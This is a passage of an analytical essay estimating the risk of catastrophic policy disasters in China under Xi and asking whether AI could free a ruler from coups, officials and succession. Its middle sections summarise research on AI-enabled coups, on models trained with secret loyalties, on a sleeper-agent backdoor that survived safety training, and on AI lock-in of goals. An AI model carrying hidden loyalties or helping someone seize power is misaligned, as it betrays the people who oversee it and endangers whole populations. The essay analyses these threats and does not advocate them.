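The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Mao's colleagues could still restrain him in 1956, and both disasters began after they had stopped doing so. From the start of 1958 until his death, the rate was about 11 per cent a year. This may be a better guide to the risk under an unchecked ruler, but it is too high because the starting date was chosen to match the start of a disaster.

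### The years since 2018

The legislature abolished the presidential term limit in March 2018, nearly nine years ago. The chance of no disaster in that time is about 52 per cent at Mao's rate and about 92 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent a year. The absence of a disaster so far is less than twice as likely under the low rate as under Mao's, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion about which rate applies. We could rule out Mao's rate at the 95 per cent standard only if there were no disaster until about 2058, when Xi would be 105.

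If the 2022 reopening counts, the rate since 2018 is one disaster in nine years, or about 11 per cent a year, which is higher than the rate under Mao. I would not take that figure seriously, because a single disputed event can change the rate greatly over such a short period.

### Which group does China belong to?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar cases in which they can count how often something happened. China fits into several. The counts below are rough, and other people would define the classes differently.

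| Reference class | Years observed | Disasters | Rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Party since 1949 | 77 | 2 to 4 | 2.6% to 5.2% |
| The Party since Mao's death | 50 | 0 or 1 | 0% to 2% |
| Communist states since 1917 | About 850 | 6 to 9 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Personalist rulers since 1949 | About 2,300 | 3 to 8 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Great powers since 1900 | About 830 | 9 to 13 | 1.1% to 1.6% |

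For communist states, the six clearest cases are the Soviet famines of 1921, 1932 and 1946, Mao's two disasters, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Stalin's Great Terror, the Chinese killings of the early 1950s and North Korea's famine are less certain. The number of years for personalist rulers is based on the assumption that about 30 were in power at any time. The great powers are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and, from 1949, China. Their row also includes wars of choice, such as Japan's invasion of China in 1937.

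The Party's record gives the highest disaster rates, partly because people chose to study it after seeing the disasters. Adding other communist states helps correct for this, since most never had a disaster on this scale. But nearly all the communist cases happened before 1980, and several followed forced collectivisation or grain seizures, which no Chinese leader now proposes.

The figure for personalist rulers is probably too low for China, because most of those rulers governed small countries. A ruler of ten million people would have to kill a tenth of them to reach the threshold of a million deaths. In China today, a million deaths is about one person in 1,400, so a policy can be much less destructive than the Great Leap Forward and still reach it.

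Given all these classes, a risk of 0.5 to 1 per cent a year seems reasonable for China now, which would mean a 10 to 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster over 20 years. This is a judgement, and someone could defend half or double that annual risk without contradicting any of the counts.

### How widely outcomes vary under autocrats

Disasters on this scale are too rare for a good comparison between kinds of government. Economists have more data on growth, which they can estimate for almost every country and year.

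In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), the economist Raaj Sah explained why outcomes might vary more under autocracies. A family that gives its whole fortune to one investment manager has the same expected return as one that divides it among several who are equally good on average, but its actual return varies more. Sah thought the same was true of political authority, so outcomes should vary most under an absolute dictator. He accepted that some centralised societies do very well, such as Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and South Korea under Park Chung-hee.

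Shared decisions can also prevent mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a major policy. If they judge independently and vote, the majority will be wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the other six always follow the leader, the chance is still 10 per cent. The benefit also disappears if they all make the same mistake, as most of Mao's colleagues did in 1958.

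*Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (2002) tested Sah's idea and found that growth varied more under centralised rule, both between and within countries. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used data going back to 1789 and compared average growth in income per head over each decade.

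| Yearly growth, averaged over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation (how widely results spread) | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Worst tenth of decades | −1.6% or lower | 0.1% or lower |
| Worst twentieth of decades | −2.7% or lower | −0.5% or lower |

An economy that shrinks by 2.7 per cent a year loses about a quarter of its size in a decade. Knutsen names China during the Great Leap Forward as an example of an extreme collapse. He also points out that autocracies may exaggerate their growth figures, so the true collapses could be worse than recorded.

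When he allowed for lasting differences between countries and divided governments into democracies and autocracies, the difference in year-to-year volatility was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when he used a finer scale of democracy. Some of the variation therefore probably comes from the countries themselves.

The limits China placed on its leaders after Mao matter more when comparing kinds of autocracy. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) report raw growth figures for 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Income per head grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with working institutions, and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. After adjusting for other differences, they found a clear growth penalty for autocracy under five of eight ways of classifying governments. Whenever a penalty appeared,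 it was concentrated in personalist regimes. They name Xi as a leader who has systematically removed institutional checks.

They found that autocracies with strong institutions grew about as fast as democracies, which suggests that the post-Mao limits did some good. But growth still varied more in those autocracies than in democracies, so the limits probably left some of the extra danger in place. Knutsen also found that single-party regimes grew faster than personalist ones. But he found no sign that autocracies with stronger legislatures grew faster, so not every formal limit on a ruler seems to help.

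Still, slow growth under personalist rulers may have other causes, since countries in trouble may be more likely to end up with such a ruler. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided much of this problem by studying leaders' unexpected deaths, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. From 57 cases, it estimated that a typical difference in quality between leaders changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect did not appear in democracies.

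They found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after leaders died, but such conflicts were rare enough that the study could have missed a real effect. This limitation matters because economic growth is only a stand-in for the risk of mass death. Venezuela's economy collapsed under Nicolás Maduro with far fewer than a million deaths.

We also can't easily tell which rulers are dangerous. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the effects of 650 leaders on economic growth and could distinguish only about 45 from zero. It found that leaders' quality varied more in autocracies, but growth there is so erratic that luck hides much of the difference. A country's average growth under a leader was almost useless as a measure of his contribution. China's growth under Xi is therefore weak evidence about his judgement, and even weaker evidence about how he would act in a crisis.

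### The comparison with the United States

People who debate AI policy often compare the records of the American and Chinese governments to judge which would be safer with very powerful AI. Some say that nothing in recent American history matches Mao's disasters. This is true of deaths at home. Slavery and the destruction of Native American societies were catastrophes on a comparable scale, but they happened in the nineteenth century and earlier.

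The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest recent case and a useful check on the Chinese figures. The United States had lost about 1.1 million people to the disease by the end of 2022. At Singapore's death rate it would have lost about 170,000, so better policy might have prevented roughly 0.9 million deaths. The same rough method gives 0.7 to 1.2 million for China's reopening, based on the two central estimates. If the reopening counts as a Chinese disaster, the American pandemic should therefore count as a near miss, in a population about a quarter the size of China's. Many people and institutions contributed to the American failure, including two presidents, fifty state governments and millions of people who refused vaccines, but it weakens any claim that only a dictatorship could fail so badly.

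If the Great Leap Forward was a well-meant mistake, a repeat may be less likely today, because governments may make fewer mistakes as they learn more. China's leaders now know what happens when the state takes too much grain, and they have much better statistics. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched on purpose, and it applies only partly to the famine. Fan and colleagues put about three-quarters of the famine deaths in 1960 and 1961, after Mao had removed Peng Dehuai from his post for warning him about the harm, which good intentions can't excuse. Greater knowledge also doesn't remove the risk of mistakes if nobody dares to use it, as the end of zero-COVID showed.

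Some also argue that the comparison should include foreign policy. In *About the US vs. China argument*, a forum thread, one participant wrote that people who live far from both countries are more likely to be hit by American bombs than Chinese ones. Others mention the US-backed coups in Iran and Guatemala, and the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which the US encouraged. One person also blamed the World Bank under Robert McNamara for helping to install the Indonesian regime, but McNamara did not take over the bank until 1968.

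The Vietnam War is the strongest American example. Most estimates of total deaths are above a million, and some are above three million. North Vietnam also chose to fight, but American leaders sent half a million troops and bombed the country for years. The war probably meets the definition of tail risk used here, which would mean that a democracy has passed the threshold since 1949.

Counting deaths abroad adds to the Chinese total as well. Mao approved Kim Il-sung's plan to invade South Korea in 1950, and the war that followed killed two to three million people. His government was later the main foreign supporter of the Khmer Rouge, so Beijing shares the blame for Cambodia if Washington shares it for what its Indonesian allies did. China has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, which counts in its favour, although for much of that time it lacked the means to fight far from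 home.

The relevant evidence for the risk to people in China is how the Party has treated its own citizens when nobody could stop it. Someone in Indonesia deciding which superpower to fear has good reason to look at each country's foreign policy instead.

The last reply is that unchecked power is dangerous in anyone's hands. In the comments on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, one reader said that democracies also select leaders who want power. Another warned against confusing an administration with the state, since American administrations change often. The research on growth supports the first reader's worry, because it links the widest swings in growth to concentrated power rather than to any one country or ideology.

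American checks on government power helped constrain the Vietnam War, but they worked slowly. Newspapers reported the war freely, opposition to it helped persuade Lyndon Johnson not to run again in 1968, and Congress eventually cut off funding. Yet American combat troops stayed from 1965 to 1973, through two presidential elections. The 58,000 American deaths did more to trigger these checks than the far larger number of Vietnamese deaths.

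At home, those checks have so far prevented anything like the Great Famine. But that record is good evidence only about presidents who need votes, money from Congress and the obedience of soldiers.

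## Could AI free a leader from the remaining checks?

A dictator can often do without votes, but he still needs many people to carry out his orders and a much smaller group within the regime not to overthrow him. The smaller group is more dangerous to him. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

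AI could reduce this dependence by watching people or replacing them. Watching is easier, and China already does a lot of it. But when surveillance software flags a disloyal officer, somebody still has to arrest him, so the ruler still needs police who obey. Replacing the police, soldiers and clerks would end that need, but it would take transformative AI.

### The people a ruler needs

In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's strongest formations, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. A court-martial sentenced him to five years in prison, and his troops went in under other officers. Several such refusals at once might have stopped the operation. To remove that danger, a ruler would need machines that could hold streets, guard buildings, tell a rebel from a bystander and keep running without a large crew of mechanics. Drones cause a large share of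 the casualties in Ukraine, but people still fly most of them, and no army is known to have ground robots that could occupy a city. Policing also still depends on people, because facial recognition can find a protester but officers have to detain him.

Software is closer to doing the work of officials. Victor Shih, who studies China's elite at the University of California, San Diego, described one such official to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. A billionaire who wants to move money out of China submits a false invoice, say for a million imported watches, and a clerk in the foreign exchange administration must approve the payment. The clerk refuses even a $100 million bribe because he expects someone in Beijing to notice and jail him within a week. He would sign if he thought nobody in Beijing was in charge.

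A program that checked every invoice would refuse in both cases. Language models can already read invoices, compare them with customs records and draft a decision. They also make mistakes and can miss forgeries, so relying on them entirely would be very risky. The ruler would gain obedience as well as honesty, because officials with room to use their judgement sometimes soften a bad policy. In 1959 provincial governments sold extra grain back to hungry villages without telling Beijing, and a system that followed its instructions exactly might not have done so.

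A ruler also needs workers, because they produce what he taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future AI economy to an oil state. A government that gets its income from oil wells, or from machines, has less reason to keep its people healthy, educated and content. This matters for China because empty local budgets helped end zero-COVID. The comparison applies only when machines do most of the work, and China is a long way from that. Its factories have more than two million industrial robots, by far the most in the world, but the country still employs over 700 million people.

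Informants are the easiest to replace. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. China would need nearly 16 million to match that ratio, and many of them would lie, settle private scores or do as little as possible. Software that reads messages and listens to calls needs only competent language models and access to the data, and the Chinese state has both.

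The elite are harder to manage, since a ruler can't simply replace all his potential rivals. He can watch them, but he has lacked time more than information. Shih says Xi spends perhaps 270 days a year in policy meetings, choosing from options his staff set out in a briefing book, and purges officials he notices stalling. An AI system could read every file and notice many more of these officials.

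AI could also record who visits whom. Hua Guofeng and Marshal Ye Jianying planned the arrest of the Gang of Four in private conversations over about four weeks, and a log of those visits would have looked suspicious. But surveillance protects whoever receives the reports, and since Mao was dead by then, the log would have gone to Hua, who was running the Party.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, is the fullest account of how a few people could use AI to take power. Anyone seizing a country has always needed the help of many others, who could refuse. The paper argues that AI that outperformed the best human experts at strategy, weapons design, hacking, administration and persuasion would make those others unnecessary. It names three things that would make a coup more likely.

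- **AI workers loyal to one person.** A head of state or the head of an AI company orders systems that follow his instructions above everything else. As they take over jobs in the government and the army, the people who might have objected leave.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who helps to build a system trains it to serve him while it seems to serve its owner. Since AI increasingly helps to build new AI, the system could pass the hidden loyalty to its successors.
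- **Exclusive access.** A few people control a system far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan, to hack or to design weapons before others can respond.

They add that a small force can be enough. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

The argument is mainly about people who do not yet hold full power, although it also covers an elected leader who uses AI to throw off constitutional limits. It fits Xi only in part, because he has no constitution to overthrow or election to cancel. The first item on the list describes him fairly well, though, because he already chairs the commission that commands the troops and could openly order machines built to obey the chairman.

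Secret loyalties in AI systems threaten the leader more than they help him. An engineer or a security official would be best placed to plant one, and ordinary testing might not reveal it. In a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

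Loyal machines would mainly protect an already dominant ruler from a coup by his colleagues. Judging by Svolik's figures, this would remove the most common way such rulers lose power.

Davidson and his co-authors propose remedies including AI that refuses illegal orders, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and shared control over military systems. All of these require someone who can enforce the rules against the leader. In China, an AI that obeyed the law would obey the Party, because the constitution establishes the Party's leadership. Loyalty to the Party might conflict with loyalty to its leader, as it did for many officials in 1966. But since 2022 the Party's charter has required members to uphold Xi's position as its core, so an AI trained on the charter would have no grounds to refuse him.

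### Facial recognition and protest, 2013 to 2020

The best measured evidence concerns facial recognition, an older and simpler technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. The study uses 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of events in news reports. It also uses 28,023 contracts between security bodies and facial-recognition companies, found among nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

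They began by testing whether local police buy the technology because of unrest. For each prefecture, an area usually made up of a city and its surrounding counties, they estimated

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + controls

The controls remove lasting differences between places and changes that affected the whole country. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest and facial recognition purchases in standard deviations and found that β was about 0.2. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

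Places with more unrest might have been buying more software for other reasons, such as a growing economy. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but does not itself give police a reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. When they looked only at unrest that the weather had helped to cause, β rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

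It is harder to tell whether the purchases work. Police buy more where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually brings out protesters had less effect where police already had more of the technology, and found that it did.

| Equipment the police already had | Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest |
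| --- | --- |
| Average amount of facial recognition | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more | 0.69 |
| Average amount of facial recognition and cameras together | 0.91 |
| One standard deviation more of the two together | 0.34 |

Facial recognition alone cut the effect by a quarter, and combining it with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no difference, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect well-run places having both more AI and less unrest.

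Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small case of AI replacing the people a government depends on. Within two years of a first contract signed after local unrest, a supplier was producing about 49 per cent more software, much of it for ordinary customers, and was three times as likely to start exporting.

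The study's estimate for facial recognition alone is fragile, since in two of four versions it passes only a loose test of statistical significance. Prefectures with more of both technologies still had more unrest in average weather, probably because police buy the equipment where trouble is common. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI "(yet)". Their data also end before the language models of the 2020s and do not cover generals or Politburo members. In November 2022 crowds gathered in Beijing and Shanghai, two of the most heavily watched cities in the world, and police identified and detained some protesters only afterwards.

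### Police, courts and Party discipline since then

Language models have extended surveillance from faces to what people write and say. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, is based on purchasing documents, company filings and job advertisements. It describes a chain of AI systems that runs from police to courts to prisons, with iFlyTek, a company known for speech recognition, as a major supplier. Beijing is pressing courts to use AI to draft paperwork and recommend judgments and sentences. If judges come to accept the recommendations by habit, the Party could change sentences across the country by adjusting one system.

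They also report that the state is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what people say in those languages. Commercial developers have little reason to build good models for such small markets. Until now, the shortage of censors who understand Tibetan gave its speakers some protection, which the state-funded models are meant to remove.

A case that OpenAI reported in October 2025 hints at the kind of surveillance individual agencies want. The company had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a warning system. The system would compare travel bookings with police records and flag journeys by Uyghurs and other people the user called high-risk. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone built it.

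Human judgement still matters in censorship. AI now finds and deletes most banned material within seconds, but Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 advertisements for censors' jobs and found that companies still wanted people who could recognise a political joke or a new code word. The researchers expect that need to shrink. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the research. Contracts and advertisements are better evidence of what officials buy and want than of how well the tools work.

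Evidence about AI in the Party's discipline system is older and more limited. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 on a program called Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the Party's discipline inspectors. It compared more than 150 government databases to find officials whose property, bank transfers or relatives' businesses did not match their income. According to the newspaper, it had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, although the trial covered only about 1 per cent of the country. Several local governments then switched it off, partly because it could flag a suspect but could not explain why, and apparently also because it made local leaders uncomfortable.

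No public evidence shows that AI played a part in Xi's purges of He Weidong, Zhang Youxia or other senior figures since 2023. Shih does not mention it in his account of how Xi controls the Party. Inspectors already have phone records, bank records and prisoners who will talk, and Xi seems to have more trouble finding people he can trust than finding evidence against the people he has.

### When the ruler dies

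Mao's death ended the Cultural Revolution after every institution had failed to stop it. A dictator's death rarely ends the regime, however. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. The Chinese regime also survived in 1976, but its policies changed because Mao's heirs wanted something different.

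In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. He argued that such governments have usually softened when a true believer died and a less convinced successor took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Successors also had doubts because they could see that freer countries were richer. Caplan thought technology could weaken both effects. A ruler who lived much longer would delay the succession, and better ways to test officials' loyalty would help him pick an heir who never changed course. A world government would remove the foreign examples. Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 per cent, which he admitted was a guess.

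AI has made a more direct form of lock-in imaginable. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how it could work. A ruler would train an AI system to hold his goals and to judge new situations as he would. Because computers can copy digital information without error and compare the copies, the goals need not drift as a human institution's do. Other AI systems, including police and armed ones, would enforce the first system's decisions. If no foreign power could overthrow this arrangement, it could outlast its founder by a very long time.

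A leader's death would stop being a check only if all of those steps worked, and the second is the easiest. A system built to pursue Xi's goals would matter only if his successors could not switch it off or retrain it. If the next general secretary gained control of it, he could reverse the policy as freely as Hua did in 1976, and he would have a much better police force. This weaker kind of lock-in, in which the Party becomes impossible to remove but its leaders still change, seems far more likely than continued rule by a system that pursues a dead leader's goals. It would also be less dangerous, because a new leader could still end a disaster that his predecessor refused to admit.

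AI might also make it harder to tell when a leader has stopped ruling. In his last months Mao could barely speak, and his nephew Mao Yuanxin carried his instructions to the Politburo. People close to a failing leader could now produce convincing documents, recordings and video in his name, and colleagues who suspected this would find it hard to prove. The risk of disaster would then continue under people nobody had chosen to rule.

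Xi is 73. In September 2025 a live microphone caught him and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of people living to 150 this century. No existing treatment can extend life nearly that far, so someone will probably succeed Xi within about twenty years.

Shih expects the succession to Xi to go badly. He thinks a named heir under a dominant leader is in danger, as Mao's heirs were. The men who arrested the Gang of Four had known one another for decades and could settle matters among themselves, but Xi's Politburo contains people from separate bureaucracies who have little reason to trust each other, probably by design. Shih suggests that a relative who could not take the top post, such as Xi's wife or daughter, might keep the leadership together while the factions settled their differences. He also thinks officials from the defence industry could help stabilise the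 system, since they would support any leader who maintained their subsidies.

Advanced surveillance would make such a contest more dangerous for the losers. Whoever took control of the surveillance system in the first days could track every rival at once, so each faction would have reason to strike early.

### The Party's own fear of AI

China's leaders do not want AI to escape their control either. At the Davos meeting in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member responsible for technology, argued against developing AI at full speed before anyone knew how to brake. Shih thinks Ding was sincerely stating the leadership's view. He told Patel that the Party fears someone outside China, or even inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power. He expects the Party to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping the system if necessary.

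Shih is "all but certain" that DeepSeek, the company whose cheap and capable model surprised the industry in January 2025, has such a team at its headquarters, because every large Chinese internet company has one. His example of an emergency is a model that begins to spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors can delete it. Patel objected that the reaction to DeepSeek had been enthusiastic, with companies rushing to adopt the model and Xi meeting its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Shih replied that the Party would both fund the technology and install controls on it.

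Under a national standard issued in 2025, which Ryan and colleagues describe, developers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or undesirable. They must also check at least 4,000 items from each dataset by hand, and 96 per cent must pass. These rules would help stop a chatbot from criticising the Party but would do little against a hidden loyalty, because a sample of 4,000 could pass with 160 bad items and a planted instruction might need only a few examples.

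This caution makes it less likely that Xi would hand his army to machines soon. A ruler who dismissed his human soldiers would have nobody left to use against an AI that stopped obeying, so he is safest keeping both. But the caution protects the country only while many different people can shut the systems down, because a technician who can stop a malfunctioning system can also stop one carrying out a terrible order. A leader who understood this would want to control the shutdown himself, and Xi already chairs the commission on cybersecurity, while Ding runs its staff.

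### Who would run the systems

A ruler who relies on AI has to rely on the people who maintain it. Chinese leaders have faced this problem before. Zhou Yongkang controlled the police and the security services until 2012, and Shih says that this made him a threat to the whole leadership, so Xi persuaded Hu Jintao to help bring Zhou down. The person in charge of an AI system that watched every official and ran part of the police would have more power than Zhou did.

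Xi can choose someone loyal, but Egorov and Sonin's model of dictators and advisers suggests that more able advisers are better at judging when to betray a dictator. Shih says Xi may trust He Lifeng, the vice-premier for finance, because he is not very good and so depends on Xi. Shih rates Ding higher, among the best quarter of the Politburo for this job, but can't explain why Xi trusts him. Xi and Ding worked together directly for only one year in Shanghai, though Ding later ran Xi's office.

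The usual answer is to divide the work. One agency could build the system, another could operate it and a third could inspect both, much as Chinese leaders have long divided their security services. Several people could then still interfere, which would be some check on the leader, but a weaker one than an army, because a few hundred engineers are easier to watch, reward and frighten than two million soldiers. But the engineers would be much harder to replace, and a purge like the one that emptied the Central Military Commission could leave nobody who understood the system.

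### Competing companies

Competition among Chinese AI companies is a real obstacle to a secret coup. Chinese AI comes from rival private companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, and several of them publish their models for anyone to download. No single company could hide its secrets from the rest for long, and if the police and the army bought from different companies, their systems would not share the same hidden flaw.

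Private ownership of technology companies does little to obstruct the government. Chinese law makes every platform responsible for what its users post, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies. Ryan and colleagues argue that this market has made censorship cheaper and quicker. Beraja and colleagues found a similar effect in facial recognition. Of 7,837 companies, 1,095 won security contracts, and there was no sign that this hurt the others.

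Private ownership also gives little protection in a dispute. The crackdown that began in late 2020 showed founders how quickly the leadership can destroy a fortune. If the most advanced systems came to need more chips and electricity than several companies could each obtain, the government could choose one company. Shih thought Ding would then have to share authority with the officials responsible for power plants and investment, unless Xi simply ordered that he have sole charge.

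### How much Xi has done without AI

Xi used no advanced technology to end term limits, ignore the retirement age when it suited him and fill the Standing Committee with allies. Shih attributes his success to patience. As a local official in Fujian in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Xi spent an unusual amount of time with army officers, had a dormitory built for them and joined an anti-aircraft regiment. When he took power decades later, some of those officers were generals, and he promoted them. He then removed his rivals one at a time, each time finding allies against the most threatening, as Stalin had done with paper files.

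This is a good argument against treating AI as the cause of China's return to personalist rule. It also means AI could add less in the near future, because a leader whom the Central Committee already obeys gains little from predicting its votes. The argument applies less to the checks that Xi could not abolish by controlling appointments. These include his own death and the possibility that millions of people will refuse to go along with a policy, as they did in November 2022, and that the government won't have enough willing police to make them. Censors deleted videos of the Urumqi fire for days, but people copied them faster than the censors worked, and crowds formed before the police knew who would come. A state that could read every message as it was sent might have stopped the protests on the first evening. Zero-COVID would probably have failed anyway, because the virus was already spreading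 too fast to contain, but the leadership would have had one less reason to admit the failure.

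## Would AI make a disaster like the Great Leap Forward less likely or more likely?

AI would probably have prevented much of the Great Famine if Mao had wanted to know the true size of the harvest and had let his colleagues act on it. For most of 1959 he did neither. AI would have done little to stop the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched on purpose, and might have made it deadlier. So whether AI makes another disaster less likely depends on how good its information is and on what the leader wants to do with it.

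### Measuring without the officials

In 1958, harvest figures passed through several layers of officials, and each layer had a reason to raise them. Instruments that send readings straight to Beijing would bypass those officials. China has tried this with air pollution, because cities used to supply the readings their superiors judged them by.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied what happened when Chinese cities switched to automatic air pollution monitors. Cities switched on different days, and the air would not get dirtier just because a new machine started up, so a sudden jump in the readings is a sign that the old ones were false. Across 654 before-and-after comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (dust and soot small enough to breathe in) rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed up. A summary by the American Economic Association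 shows increases in more than 70 per cent of cities, so the tampering was widespread. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, since people could now see how polluted the air was.

Harvests are harder to measure than dust, but in 1958 even a rough figure would have been enough to show that the reported harvest was inflated. The lowest estimate Mao received that November was 375 million tonnes, and the real harvest was about 200 million. A satellite estimate off by up to a quarter would have been between 150 and 250 million.

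Officials can also interfere with machines. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the inlets of air-quality monitors, and a court later jailed several of them. They were punished because the leadership had declared a war on pollution and wanted true readings, whereas in 1958 it wanted record harvests.

### Could a computer plan an economy?

Some people expect AI to go further and make central planning work. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that central planning could not work. If the state owned all the land and machinery, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices and planners could not tell which use of them was cheapest. Friedrich Hayek later added that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived, such as which field floods or which machine is standing idle, and that the people who have it often can't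 put it into a report.

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, distinguishes computing a plan from knowing what to produce. It argues that even opponents of planning now accept that computing is not the obstacle, and that standard machine learning can forecast demand as long as consumption changes slowly. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, expects superintelligent AI to make central planning competitive with markets for the first time, and concludes that a Chinese economy run this way "is likely to avoid catastrophic blunders like the Great Leap Forward". One reader replied that an economy with such AI might be so much more complicated than today's that it would still need markets.

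Recent studies of this question have produced results that seem to conflict. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes a simulation in which a central planner clearly outperformed independent firms following either of two sets of rules. The planner knew what people demanded, tracked how much of each product went into making the others, and supplied essentials first. But the firms' rules were crude, and the result doesn't refute Hayek, according to the paper.

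*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) turns Mises's argument into the formal question of whether some allocation of resources achieves a given goal in a given economy. The paper concludes that no algorithm running on a physical device can answer this in every case. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because a government only needs an adequate plan for one country.

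Neither result helps with false inputs, the main problem in 1958. A planner decides how much land to sow by dividing the grain it wants by the expected yield. The true yield was about 1.6 tonnes a hectare, so a crop of 200 million tonnes needed 125 million hectares. If the same land had really produced 375 million tonnes, the yield would have been 3 tonnes, and 67 million hectares would have seemed enough. A program told to free land and workers for steel would have taken nearly half the grain land out of use, doing far more damage than Mao's officials, who cut the sown area by about 13 per cent using the same figures.

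AI planning would also put existing safeguards at risk. Chinese households now keep or sell what they grow, and prices rise where food is short. If the state switched to a single AI planning system because it was more efficient in good years, everyone would again depend on one plan for distributing food.

The same caution applies to the hope that AI will create so much wealth that hunger disappears. Larger harvests and better seeds would leave a wider margin against shortages, but Meng and colleagues estimate that the countryside had enough food on average in 1959 too. Abundance protects people who own food or can buy it, so it would protect them less if machines did most of the work and the government distributed what they produced.

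### Spirals of delusion

The best-known case against the optimists is *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay by three political scientists published in *Foreign Affairs* two months before ChatGPT came out. It treats governments as systems that act, observe the results and adjust. Elections, newspapers and protests show a democratic government, however roughly, when a policy has failed. An autocrat learns less because he frightens people into silence. He may hope to use machine learning to find out what his subjects think without the risk of letting them say it in public.

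Some people think AI will mislead an autocratic leader. A learning algorithm needs a goal and examples, and in an autocracy the leader's beliefs shape both. If the police train a system on past arrests to find dissidents, it will send them back to the groups they already distrust, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. People in a democracy can protest when they notice such a bias, but in an autocracy the officials share it and nobody else can safely point it out. The system's output then reflects the leader's own views while appearing impartial to him.

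One of their examples is Xi's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a triumph of big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and that some of those villagers had become poor again. Another is the start of the COVID-19 epidemic. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, China built an internet system for reporting infectious diseases, but the local authorities in Wuhan didn't use it.

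The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument in an experiment with Chinese censorship data. His abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in which the more a government represses people, the more carefully they write, and the less useful their words are for training AI. Systems for spotting forbidden content became less accurate where past censorship had been heavier. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), adding much more of the same poor data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that users also keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade the censors, and expects authoritarian governments to turn to foreign platforms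 for the missing examples.

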